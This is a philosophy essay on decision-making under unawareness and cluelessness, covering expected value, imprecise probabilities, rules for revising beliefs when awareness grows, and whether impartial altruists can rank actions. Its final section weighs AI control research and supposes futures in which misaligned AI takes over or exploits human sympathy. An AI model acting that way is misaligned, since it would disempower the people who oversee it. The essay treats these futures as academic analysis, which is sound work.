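# Unawareness and cluelessness: can we act for the impartial good when we cannot foresee the relevant outcomes?

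## Unforeseen outcomes and how they differ from uncertainty

In decision theory, unawareness means having to choose without having thought of some outcome that matters to the choice, or having thought of it only in broad outline. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person can list the possible outcomes but does not know which will happen. Economists and computer scientists were the first to model unawareness, and philosophers took it up later. It is also a problem for ethics, because people who try to do what is best for everyone, including people in the distant future, have never thought of many of the consequences of their choices.

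### The conservationist's decision

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson describe a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. Prickly pear, an imported cactus, is thriving. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep spending all her resources on uprooting the cactus by hand. As she sees it, the choice depends on whether the moth will eat the cactus. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

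The standard way to compare her options is by expected value, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures for the outcomes, so the numbers below are invented.

| | Moth eats the cactus (probability 0.7) | Moth does not eat it (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus gone: 100 | Cactus thrives, resources wasted: −20 | 64 |
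| Carry on as before | Cactus thrives: 0 | Cactus thrives: 0 | 0 |

The expected value of releasing the moth is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64, so she should release it. Then she sees a moth settle on a native plant and realizes that the release could introduce a new pest. Suppose she values this outcome at −500 and gives it a probability of 0.15. She splits the remaining 0.85 between the two original outcomes in the same ratio as before, so their probabilities become 0.595 and 0.255. The expected value of release is now 59.5 − 5.1 − 75 = −20.6, so she should leave the moth in its box. With these values, any pest probability above about 0.113 would reverse the decision.

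Unlike the pest, a drought is a possibility she has already thought of and included in her calculation. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson with slightly different probabilities, she is 0.9 confident that the moth will eat the cactus if there is no drought and 0.6 confident if there is one. She thinks a drought is as likely as not, so her present confidence is 0.75. With the payoffs in the table, the release is worth 70 to her now, 88 if she hears there will be no drought and 52 if she hears there will be one. The 70 is the average of the other two values, so it already reflects her uncertainty about the drought.

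The real introduction of the moth to Australia went better. Prickly pear had overrun about 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales before the first moths were released in 1926, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication*, and by 1933 most of that land was clear. The scientists were also more aware than the imaginary conservationist, because they ran feeding tests beforehand to make sure the moth would not attack other plants. The harm began after people introduced the moth to the Caribbean in 1957, where prickly pears are native and it attacked the local species. By 1989 it had reached Florida, and Zimmermann, Moran and Hoffmann, in *The Renowned Cactus Moth*, treat it as a threat to the native prickly pears of the United States and Mexico.

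### What counts as unawareness

Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without further evidence or reflection. They call the lack of this awareness "limited awareness" because people can be more or less aware.

The definition covers a wide range of cases. At one end are possibilities for which nobody has the concepts. Early industrialists, for example, could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect. At the other end is absent-mindedness, as when someone compares careers carefully on pay, hours and prestige but forgets about health. The conservationist falls somewhere between, because she knows what moths and pests are but has not considered that a moth could be a pest. Steele and Stefánsson treat all of these alike because in each case the decision leaves out a consideration that should have counted.

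Unawareness does not always lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some saw importing coal as a viable alternative. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who chose it could not have had the climate in mind, which Steele and Stefánsson regard as one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

A person can be unaware of an outcome in two ways, and each requires a different correction. She may have left the outcome out altogether. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat considers that the rent may or may not go up, but overlooks the possibility that the landlord will sell. She can correct this by adding a case to her list, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. Or a person may have listed an outcome under a description too coarse for her to value. The tenant had considered buying, but had not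 distinguished buying with high interest rates from buying with low ones. She can correct this by splitting the case, which they call refinement.

The moth example can illustrate either. The calculation above treated the pest as an extra outcome, which fits a conservationist who had implicitly assumed that the moth would harm nothing else. But her list of outcomes may instead have been complete, with "cactus gone" covering both the futures in which the moth stops at the cactus and those in which it goes on to the native plants. Suppose that, of the 0.7 probability she gave to "cactus gone", 0.55 belongs to the futures in which the moth stops, worth 100, and 0.15 to those in which it goes on, worth −500. Then "cactus gone" was worth about −29 on average, not 100, and the release has an expected value of −26, so her original answer was wrong.

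### The impartial good and cluelessness

The conservationist's aim is narrow, which limits how many relevant outcomes she could fail to foresee. Impartial altruism is the aim of making things go better for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. For someone with this aim, every lasting effect of an action bears on its value. Most descriptions of the future are too coarse to capture everything that matters to this aim. For example, "Civilisation survives for another million years" is compatible with almost any amount of happiness or misery.

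Before philosophers turned to unawareness, they had a related worry about cluelessness. A person is clueless when she cannot say whether the total consequences of one action are better than, worse than or just as good as those of another. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates a harmless version from a serious one. Her example of the harmless version is helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people and, through them, many others, and so changes which children strangers conceive. One of those children, or a descendant, could be a murderous dictator. But for every way that helping could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that not helping could. Greaves concludes that the two possibilities deserve equal probability and cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will almost certainly not cancel.

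This argument relies on the principle that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence does not favour any of them. The philosopher James Lenman had objected that this principle is false, and it leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if the options are a list of colours. Greaves accepts this but replies that some restricted form of the principle must still be sound, since everyday and scientific reasoning both rely on it, and that the old lady example is a clear case where it applies.

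The serious version is what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises for a pair of actions under three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend, systematically, to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

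Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size in ways that are hard to estimate, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The considerations on each side do not match one for one the way they did in the stories about the dictator. People are not obliged to treat the two possibilities as equally likely just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

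Unawareness can produce the same situation. Suppose the conservationist suspects that she has missed something. Other biological controls released in Australia turned out badly, which is a reason to think that whatever she has missed counts against releasing the moth. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case what she has missed may count in favour of releasing it. It is not obvious how to weigh these two reasons against each other.

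Still, unawareness and complex cluelessness can each occur without the other. In the argument about population, we already know the considerations but have trouble weighing them. Someone treating a headache is unaware of many things that might follow from taking a pill, but can decide easily because hardly any of them matter to the purpose. One can also hold that unawareness calls for some change to standard decision theory without accepting that it leaves anyone clueless.

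### Deciding with a set of probabilities

If the evidence does not support one probability over nearby ones, perhaps a rational person should not have a single probability. Greaves explores this suggestion but allows that the orthodox view, on which everyone settles on precise probabilities, may be correct. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, develops the suggestion further. On the suggested view, a set of probability functions, called a representor, represents a person's state of belief. Each function is a complete assignment of probabilities, and the evidence does not single one out.

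An action then has a range of expected values, so the person needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen defends the maximality rule as a plausible candidate. This rule excludes an action only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the representor.

In the three-outcome version of the moth case, the release is worth 64 − 564*p*, where *p* is the probability of a pest. If the conservationist can say only that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.20, the release is worth anything from 35.8 to −48.8. Carrying on as before is worth 0 whatever *p* is. Neither option is better on every probability function in that range, so the rule permits both. If she could narrow *p* to between 0.02 and 0.10, the release would be worth between about 52.7 and 7.6, and she would have to release the moth. A range of probabilities therefore leaves the choice open only if the resulting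 values fall on both sides of zero.

Where they do, the two options are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, a bonus of 5 for releasing the moth would make her prefer to release it. But with the bonus, the range runs from −43.8 to 40.8, so she still has no preference.

Mogensen concedes that, with three or more options, the rule can permit one that is not the best on any function in the set. Suppose the conservationist could also release the moth on half the land, and that this is worth half as much as the full release, minus a fixed loss of 5. The half release beats carrying on when *p* is low and beats the full release when *p* is high, so neither alternative excludes it. Yet for every value of *p*, one of the other two options does better. A stricter rule, which permits only actions that are best on at least one function, would forbid it. Mogensen thinks the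 stricter rules have problems of their own, and claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss.

### Whether unawareness is only more uncertainty

This machinery is unnecessary if a person can treat what she has not thought of like anything else she does not know. Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue that she can. They defend the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's important decisions, and they use an example to raise a difficulty for it. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific and industrial revolutions. He might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today have every reason to suspect that they are in a similar position.

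Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness does not require any deep change to the theory. They point out that everyone works with coarse models, and that a finer model might well change the expected values, but so might learning any ordinary fact. The question is what it is rational to do before finding out. For outcomes missing from the model, they would add a single catch-all entry covering everything the person has not thought of. They also hold that a comparison between the options people have thought of can still be sound even if nobody has thought of the best one. They accept that a person who knows she is unaware of things may need to adjust her probabilities and values, but they claim that she can make the adjustment and then calculate as usual.

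Anthony DiGiovanni, whose 2025 essays made unawareness a central objection to impartial altruism, rejects the comparison between unawareness and missing facts. Under uncertainty, a person can specify what she is trading off. Suppose one action saves two more lives than another in one possible world, but one fewer in a second world that is three times as likely. The other action is better. She uses her values to judge what each world is worth and the probabilities to decide how much each should count, and the expected value combines the two. Under unawareness, she has only a vague description that covers a great many possible worlds, or no description at all. She can still write down a number, but it comes from a further guess about what the description contains rather than from her values, and that guess needs its own justification.

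DiGiovanni argues that a description is coarse only if it leaves out something that matters to the person using it. This answers the objection that gamblers price bets on a die without trouble, even though it can come to rest in countless positions that nobody has ever listed. Gamblers care only about which face is up, and "It lands on four" leaves out nothing that affects the payout. An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and a sentence or two about the future leaves nearly all of that out.

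That answer seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that the two sides are asking different questions. Greaves and MacAskill ask what a person should do given the assessments she has. By that standard, the conservationist was rational to release the moth when the expected value came to 64, and the pest was bad luck. DiGiovanni asks what justifies those assessments. They do need justification, but they can sometimes have it. If the conservationist had set aside a probability of 0.15 for surprises before she thought of the pest, she would only have had to judge whether the surprises were likely to be worse, on average, than about −363. The record of earlier releases gives her some evidence for that judgment. There is no comparable record for effects on everyone over the whole future, and from there DiGiovanni goes on to argue that an impartial altruist has no justified preference between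 any two actions.

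## Steele and Stefánsson's case: cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

People can often predict that they will become more aware, but not what they will become aware of, because predicting it would already make them aware of it. For example, someone may buy a film festival ticket partly in the hope of discovering genres she has never heard of. Steele and Stefánsson set out to reconcile these two facts.

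Steele and Stefánsson's most ambitious example is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its supporters admit that most of the side effects are unknown. A policy-maker deciding on it can be fairly sure that she has missed something. Steele and Stefánsson ask how she should revise her probabilities once she finds out what it is, and how she should allow for it beforehand.

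### Adding possibilities to a decision model

Both questions require a way to represent what a person is aware of. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat starts with four possibilities: she rents or buys, and the rent on her current flat goes up or does not. Adding the possibility that her landlord sells the flat expands her list to six, and distinguishing high from low interest rates if she buys refines it into nine.

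One way to model these changes is to give her a catch-all from the start, such as "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement". Thinking of the sale then refines her list rather than expanding it, because the catch-all already covered the sale. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general model for two reasons. First, to make sense of a catch-all that covers everything she has not thought of, she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, and they doubt that she could have it. Second, many people do not suspect that they are missing anything, so a model with a catch-all misdescribes how they reason.

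Their own model starts from the simple statements that a person has in mind, such as "I rent" and "the rent goes up". A possibility is any combination of these that she regards as consistent. When she thinks of a new statement, the whole set of possibilities changes. Her probabilities for the possibilities must add up to one, so her list always looks complete to her. For example, a tenant who has not thought of a sale is certain that her flat will remain available at some rent.

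Steele and Stefánsson allow a "subjective catch-all" for people who do suspect that they have overlooked some possibilities. It stands for the possibilities a person thinks she may have left out and may be able to fill in later, not for everything she has in fact left out.

### Revising probabilities after a surprise

When people learn an ordinary fact, the standard rule is conditionalization. They drop the possibilities that the fact excludes and scale up the rest, keeping the ratios between them. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a similar rule for awareness growth, which they call Reverse Bayesianism:

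*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*)

Here *P* gives the person's probabilities before her awareness grows, and *P*⁺ gives them afterwards. *A* and *B* are any two mutually exclusive propositions that she already had in mind and that had probabilities above zero. The conservationist followed this rule when she added the possibility of the pest, since 0.595 to 0.255 is the same ratio as 0.7 to 0.3.

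Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday.

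Suppose, using invented figures, that you first gave the affair a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2. You now think there is a 0.5 probability of a party, and that the probability of an affair is 0.1 if there is one and still 0.8 if there isn't. Your new probability for the affair is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for friendship. The ratio of affair to friendship has fallen from 4 to about 0.8, even though you have done nothing irrational.

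A defender of the rule could say that this change happens in two steps. Becoming aware of the party leaves the ratio unchanged, and a separate piece of learning then alters it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step, so the only reason to posit it is to save the rule.

Something does stay fixed in this example. If there is no party, the affair is still 0.8 likely. Awareness Rigidity turns this into a general rule:

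*P*⁺(*A* | *T*\*) = *P*(*A*)

*T*\* is the narrowest proposition in the new set that covers everything the person used to regard as possible. In the example, it amounts to "there is no party".

This rule fails too, most clearly for refinements. A filmgoer considers whether her local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language also matters, because she speaks both languages poorly. She knows that the owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. This makes her think a thriller more likely. But she has only split her old possibilities, so *T*\* still covers everything and Awareness Rigidity would forbid any change.

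Anna Mahtani (2021) gives a second counterexample in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If you give Stonehenge 0.1, the lion drops to 0.4 and heads stays at 0.5. Given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, the probability of the lion is now 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, whereas Awareness Rigidity would keep it at 0.5.

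Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Awareness Rigidity might hold for pure expansions. They keep a restricted form of Reverse Bayesianism, on which the ratio between the probabilities of two old propositions stays the same if the new possibility does not favour either over the other and Awareness Rigidity happens to hold for both. For example, the news that the landlord may sell should not change how likely the tenant thinks noisy neighbours are compared with quiet ones. But the restricted rule follows from its conditions by logic alone, so it does not help anyone judge whether those conditions hold. The conservationist would have to judge for herself whether a moth with a taste for native plants is also less likely to eat the cactus.

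Others have continued to look for a rule. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of Reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos responds that her cases conflate how a person's set of possibilities changes with how their probabilities should then carry over, and that we need to answer the first question before the second. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), Pettigrew examines whether the standard arguments for conditionalization can be extended to awareness growth, and he too rejects Reverse Bayesianism.

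### Allowing for surprises in advance

Because there is no general rule for revising probabilities afterwards, what the policy-maker does beforehand matters more. Steele and Stefánsson compare two models of her decision. In the first, her list of outcomes is complete and each outcome is fully described. The second allows coarse descriptions and adds a column for a subjective catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, so those below are invented.

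| | Planet cools, minor side effects | Planet cools, severe smog | Something she has not thought of | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a catch-all** | | | | |
| Deploy | 100 (probability 0.75) | 20 (probability 0.25) | – | 80 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **With a catch-all** | | | | |
| Deploy | 100 (probability 0.675) | 20 (probability 0.225) | −1,000 (probability 0.1) | −28 |
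| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deployment is better in every outcome she can name, but in the second model she should still refrain. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1, she should refrain when she values deployment in the catch-all at less than −720. If she gives it a probability of 0.01, that value would have to be below −7,920.

The zero for refraining in the catch-all column is also an assumption, since a planet that keeps warming may produce surprises too. If refraining is worth −400 in that column, its expected value is −40, and deployment is again the better choice. Her choice therefore depends on how much worse she expects the surprises to be under one option than under the other.

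Steele and Stefánsson argue that using expected value to decide whether to deploy need not be reckless. A policy-maker who refuses for fear of the unknown can still be maximizing expected value, because her assessment of the catch-all reflects her caution. If she would deploy given the outcomes she has listed but refuses overall, we can infer from their model that she expects the unlisted outcomes to favour refraining by a wide margin.

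This inference fails if she suspects that she has overlooked some distinction within every outcome on her list, because she then has no fully described outcome to use as a baseline. An impartial altruist is usually in this position, since nearly all her descriptions of the future are coarse.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policy-maker can draw on experience to set the figures for the catch-all. She should expect gaps in her awareness when a situation is new or unusually complex, and she may judge the catch-all to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. They see this as close to ordinary reasoning. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can consider "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it will be a collision or a swooping magpie.

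They concede that the cyclist leaves out details because they do not matter to her decision, whereas the policy-maker leaves them out because she does not know them. DiGiovanni denies that an impartial altruist can make up for such missing details by extrapolating from the past. The policy-maker has at least some evidence from earlier technologies, although those were much smaller interventions.

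She can also try to reduce what the catch-all has to cover. Experiments may reveal outcomes she has missed. Scenario planning, which combines extreme values of a few important factors, may help her cover the range of possible futures even if she cannot describe each one in detail. For future emissions, two such factors are population and the pace of technological change. Steele and Stefánsson see the ideal result as a list so comprehensive that any later discovery only refines it, leaving the probabilities and the choice much as they were.

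### Matching one's expected future beliefs

According to Awareness Reflection, if the only change a person foresees is that her awareness will grow, her present probability for any proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she may have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her future self will know everything she knows now and more, so if she expects to become less confident in a proposition, she should be less confident in it already.

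Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She assigns probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather she has not thought of. She expects that, once she learns what that other weather could be, she will assign either 0.6 to sun and 0.2 to cloud or 0.2 to sun and 0.6 to cloud, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her expected future probability for sun is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as now, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that the ratio between her probabilities for sun and cloud will change, which Reverse Bayesianism forbids.

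The formal argument for Awareness Reflection is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her probability for sun will become 0.4 when her awareness grows. But on the supposition that this happens, she now thinks sun 0.6 likely, which violates the principle. A bookmaker sells her three bets:

1. For $30, a bet that pays $100 if her probability becomes 0.4 and the day is sunny.
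2. For $30, a bet that pays $60 if her probability does not become 0.4.
3. For $10, a bet that pays $20 if it does.

Each price is fair by her present probabilities. She has paid $70 in all. If her probability does not become 0.4, she collects $60 and has lost $10. If it does, she collects $20 from the third bet, and the bookmaker offers her $40 for a promise to pay him $100 if the day is sunny, which is also a fair price at her new probability. The promise cancels out the first bet, so she has received $60 in all and has again lost $10. If her conditional probability had been below 0.4, the bookmaker could have reversed the scheme.

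The argument assumes that being open to a sure loss is a sign of irrationality and that she judges bets by their expected value. She must also be able to assign probabilities to her possible future beliefs, though she need not know what she will become aware of. And she must be certain that only her awareness will change, so that she will be just as rational and well informed as before. Steele and Stefánsson themselves ask whether these conditions would ever plausibly hold.

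They defend a similar principle for preferences. If the policy-maker predicts that she would prefer to refrain once she was more aware, she should prefer to refrain now. Otherwise she would be willing to pay to stop her more aware self from changing course. But they exclude experiences that transform a person's values, and they mention planetary geoengineering as something that might transform the values of the whole world, so the principle may not apply to their main example. Even where it applies, it only requires her present attitudes to agree with the ones she expects to have later. She could satisfy it with either −1,000 or −100 in the catch-all column, and those figures lead to opposite choices.

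### De Canson's challenge

Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory never needed the new model. On the standard view, a rational person's possibilities always cover everything that could be the case. If she has thought only that a wrapped book might be a novel or poetry, she must also give some probability to its being neither. When she later thinks of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else". All awareness growth is then refinement, meaning that a person comes to draw distinctions she could not draw before.

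De Canson argues that we can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content, in reply to the usual objection that nobody can assign a probability to a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may reasonably think that nobody has yet formulated the true one. Conversely, she may understand two existing theories perfectly well and have no idea which is more likely to be true.

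Steele and Stefánsson cite an unpublished version of this paper and partly answer it. They agree that a person who allows for what she has missed may deserve praise, and that being abstract does not disqualify a proposition. But they want a theory that also covers people who don't suspect they have missed anything, and they think a catch-all would misdescribe those people.

De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, criticizes the model they use for these people. If a filmgoer has only thought of thrillers and comedies, the model treats her as certain that the film is one or the other, so she ought to be willing to bet her life on it. That is absurd, because not thinking of a third genre is different from believing that there is none. De Canson would include a catch-all unless the person positively believes that her list is complete. The standard theory does have a problem with someone who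 believes this falsely, but it is the familiar problem of requiring people to recognize every necessary truth.

A defender of the model could say that being offered such a bet would make the filmgoer wonder what she had missed. That seems true, but it also suggests that she was never certain in any sense that could guide a serious decision, so de Canson has the stronger argument on this point. The dispute makes little difference to the policy-maker, who already suspects a gap and has a catch-all on either view, though neither view provides the figures to put in it.

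### Global and long-run consequences

Steele and Stefánsson say that people have especially strong reasons to suspect unforeseen outcomes when making decisions about climate change and species extinction. But they take a person's aims as given and do not discuss what someone who cares impartially about the whole future should do. They also do not argue that unawareness leaves anyone clueless. They think the policy-maker may prefer deployment to refraining by an amount she can quantify, at least roughly, while knowing that she has missed something.

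Steele and Stefánsson reach this view by assuming, for simplicity, that she has precise probabilities. If she could only say that the value of deployment in the catch-all column lies between −2,000 and −200, deploying would be worth anywhere from −128 to 52, and she would have no settled preference. They have some sympathy for the idea that severe unawareness calls for imprecise probabilities, and they accept that rationality may permit them, but they would find it "very surprising indeed" if rationality required them.

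## DiGiovanni's case: preventing AI from disempowering humanity

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, opens his 2025 essays with an altruist who wants to increase total welfare across the cosmos. She has heard that the value of the future depends on a few things that may soon be settled irreversibly, such as whether superintelligent AI shares human values. She considers working on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals conflict with ours. Before committing, she asks whether this would be better than living a normal life.

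If the work succeeds and has no important side effects, humans will settle space, rather than AIs that have pushed humans aside. She would prefer this if the humans had her values, but other people's values vary widely and some frighten her. People and AIs may also differ in how much they reflect before permanently fixing their values, and in how well they cooperate. She guesses that these differences cancel out, but the guess feels arbitrary.

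She is no surer that the work would succeed. Control research could speed up AI development or make AI companies complacent, and the people she inspires to join her might have reduced the risk more in some other way. Her biggest effect might be on a race between AI developers that ends in a war with new weapons. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilizations may settle it instead, and she cannot say whether that would be better or worse. She also wonders about distant agents whose decisions are correlated with her own, and whether she is living in a simulation.

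She could move her estimate closer to zero, put wide error bars around it and carry on. DiGiovanni doubts that this would honestly describe what she believes. He offers the story as an illustration, not a proof, of how whether the answer is positive or negative can depend on outcomes she pictures coarsely. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he separates two things she would need, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. Outcome robustness means the change she aims for would be good. Implementation robustness means her work would bring about that change without doing greater harm elsewhere.

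### The premises

DiGiovanni restated the argument in June 2026 to invite critiques on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. To "c-prefer" one action to another is to prefer it because of an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences. The argument has three premises:

1. **Normative:** To justify c-preferring A to B, it is not enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. A person must in some sense "expect" that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
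2. **Conceptual:** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealized self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. The two actions are then incomparable, and she should not force a comparison with a precise number or an informal best guess.
3. **Empirical:** Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that we are not justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

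The normative premise requires only that we form expectations about what an idealized self would conclude, not that we know it. An idealized self who knew enough physics would be certain how a coin would land. But we have as much reason to think it would be certain of heads as of tails, so we can still give each a probability of one half. DiGiovanni adds that he could drop the idealized self altogether, because his point about coarse descriptions already implies that an impartial comparison has to allow for details nobody has imagined.

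In September 2026 he published clarifications in response to the critics. He accepts that there are impartial reasons to donate to an effective charity, but denies that the balance of reasons favours donating. When he calls a comparison arbitrary, he means that the person making it has no more justification for one verdict than for another, not that she lacks a formal proof.

In his most important clarification, DiGiovanni claims that we have some information about the consequences we have missed, but that it is ambiguous. Several critics had thought he was worried about consequences we have no information about, and argued that these should not affect our decisions. One example of ambiguous information is that early efforts to warn people about advanced AI, which seemed clearly good, may have encouraged the founding of the companies now racing to build it. Another is that telling people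 farmed animals are intelligent seems kind, but may lead them to eat a larger number of smaller animals. Such cases give the altruist evidence that she is missing something important about AI control, but they don't show whether it counts for or against the work.

### Expected value with the unknown included

DiGiovanni replaces the single expected value of an action with a set of values, which he calls its unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. The altruist starts with the hypotheses she has in mind and adds a catch-all for everything else. She then thinks of more specific versions of each. "Misaligned AI takes over" might include a future where the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips and another where it leaves 1% of that universe to humans.

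She can put a value on each version but cannot say how likely each one is, so she uses several probability distributions. Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10. If a distribution gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a takeover has an expected value of 2. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, its expected value is 8. The UEV of an action is the set of its expected values on all the distributions. DiGiovanni compares actions by the maximality rule, which counts one action as better than another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution.

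He admits that the ends of the resulting range are also arbitrary. He defends the range as the least bad summary of a vague state of belief, and thinks a single number would be more arbitrary.

He gives two reasons to expect very wide ranges. One is that hardly anything constrains the catch-all. Suppose the altruist campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be conscious, and then realizes that the campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by winning them sympathy. This discovery could make her either more or less pessimistic about whatever else she has missed. Say she starts with even odds that the remaining unknowns are mostly bad. If she thinks the discovery was twice as likely given mostly bad unknowns, her probability rises to two thirds. But people may notice dangers first, in which case finding one suggests that the remaining unknowns are mostly good.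 If she therefore thinks the discovery was half as likely given mostly bad unknowns, her probability falls to one third.

She also has reason to distrust the sample of hypotheses that have occurred to her. She may think more readily of a campaign's benefits if she is inclined to act, or of its dangers if she is averse to risk. Her interests, her reading and the people she talks to also influence which hypotheses she considers, and she does not know which way the overall bias goes.

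The other reason is that the hypotheses she does have are too coarse. She could try to avoid a catch-all by sorting all possible futures according to whether consciousness is hard to identify, whether the public sympathizes with AIs, and so on. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of categories, so ten features give 1,024. Each category would still include futures in which the campaign prevents atrocities against AIs and futures in which it weakens the safeguards against dangerous AIs.

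### Two calculations

DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control by considering four kinds of future. In the first three, rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently fix their values and then settle space. The fourth covers everything else. He says he made up the ranges of figures, and his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ones. The table shows three pairs of estimates from within those ranges.

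| What differs between the two estimates | Net effect on the first estimate | Net effect on the second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.5 percentage points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The work lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.2 points, and benevolent humans gain all of this, or only a fifth of it | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

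In the first pair, a future under rogue AI is worth 0.7. If a future under benevolent humans would be worth only 0.2, preventing a takeover does harm even when it works. In the last pair, the work reduces the risk of takeover, but on the second estimate most of the probability it removes from takeover goes to "something else", which is worth less than rogue AI.

A simpler example shows that the sign can remain unclear even under favourable assumptions. Suppose a future under benevolent humans is worth 70 to 75, one under rogue AI 40 to 65 and one under malevolent humans 0 to 30. The ranges do not overlap, so the altruist knows how the three futures rank. She also knows exactly what her intervention does: it moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If *B*, *R* and *M* are the values of the benevolent, rogue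 and malevolent futures, the intervention changes the expected value by

0.1 × (*B* − *R*) + 0.01 × (*M* − *R*)

The change is lowest when rogue AI is worth as much as possible and the other two as little as possible, which gives 0.1 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15. It is highest when the reverse holds, which gives 0.1 × (75 − 40) + 0.01 × (30 − 40) = 3.4. Since the range includes both negative and positive values, the intervention is incomparable with doing nothing.

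Many people would still choose the intervention. If every combination of values in the three ranges were equally likely, it would do harm in only about 0.14% of them, and the average gain would be about 1.6. DiGiovanni would reject the equal weights as another arbitrary guess, which is fair if we have no grounds for them. But the verdict then depends heavily on the maximality rule, under which a small part of the range is enough to prevent us from ranking the options.

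The example also assumes that the three values vary independently. If the same factors would make the future go well under either rogue AI or benevolent humans, so that the gap between those two values always stays above 6.5, the intervention is an improvement throughout. The example therefore shows that knowing the ranking of the outcomes is not enough to tell whether an intervention is an improvement, but whether real interventions are in this position depends on the more contestable ranges in the AI control model.

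### Attempts to restore a comparison

The most common defence is that unforeseen effects cancel out, as in Greaves's example of the old lady. William MacAskill takes this view of an action's unpredictable effects on who is born. DiGiovanni replies that the next discovery would upset such a balance. Suppose the altruist assumes that the catch-all counts neither for nor against her campaign for digital minds, and then thinks of the danger that AIs will exploit people's sympathy. She now has some reasons to be more pessimistic about the remaining unknowns and some to be less pessimistic, and it would be a coincidence if they were equally strong.

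DiGiovanni thinks she cannot always simply follow the new evidence, because it can call for an update whose direction is ambiguous, which is different from no update. This argument will not persuade someone who always has a precise probability. Such a person can accept that each discovery upsets the balance, form a new estimate and act on that. The defence then depends on whether those estimates deserve any trust.

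Gregory Lewis argues that our best guesses about which actions tend to be better should be better than nothing. Forecasters make quick guesses about complicated geopolitical questions without tracing every causal pathway, and their guesses comfortably beat chance. He thinks this is a similar task to judging which actions tend to be better.

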